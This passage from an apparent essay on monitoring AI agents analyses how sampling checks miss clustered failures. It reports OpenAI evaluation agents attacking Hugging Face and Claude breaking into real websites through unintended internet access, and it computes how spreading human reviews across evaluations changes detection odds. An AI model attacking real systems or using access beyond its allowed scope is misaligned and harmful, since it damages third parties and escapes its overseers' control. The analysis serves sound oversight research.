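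That reliance is part of its formal safety case. The February report lists findings that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One is a critical safety or security research function in which a model does nearly all the important work and no human expert routinely reviews that work closely enough to spot serious problems sufficiently often. The condition is sensible, but it doesn't include a number for "sufficiently often". The earlier thresholds for auditing a chain suggest how a laboratory might set one, but they require a value of *d* for research, which Anthropic's reports don't provide.

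### When hundreds of agents fail together

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

Failures like this are easy to find, but only by checking the evaluation where they occur. Someone who looked at three random agents from that evaluation would have had a 93% chance of seeing at least one that took part, but someone who checked thousands of agents from other evaluations might have seen nothing wrong.

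Suppose that one evaluation in 100 goes wrong in this way and that 700 of its 1,200 agents then take part. The correlation between two agents in the same evaluation is about 0.58, so by the formula for effective sample size, all 1,200 agents in one evaluation are worth fewer than two independent ones. How a laboratory spreads 300 checks makes a large difference:

| How people spend 300 checks | Chance of seeing an agent that took part |
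|---|---|
| 300 agents from one evaluation | 1% |
| 3 agents from each of 100 evaluations | 61% |
| 1 agent from each of 300 evaluations | 83% |

The calculation assumes that evaluations are in the pool that people sample, but most of Anthropic's were not. According to the April report, Anthropic's routine monitoring of internal use did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations, although the company kept records of them.

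Anthropic's incidents were also clustered. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August report, says that agents had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and broke into real websites in three incidents. Nobody noticed until the events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past runs. Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. To check for anything worse, the company had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

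According to thezvi's figures, people would have had to read about 89,000 of the 141,006 runs, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the three break-ins. Testing the network connection in a single run could have revealed the fault that led to all three.
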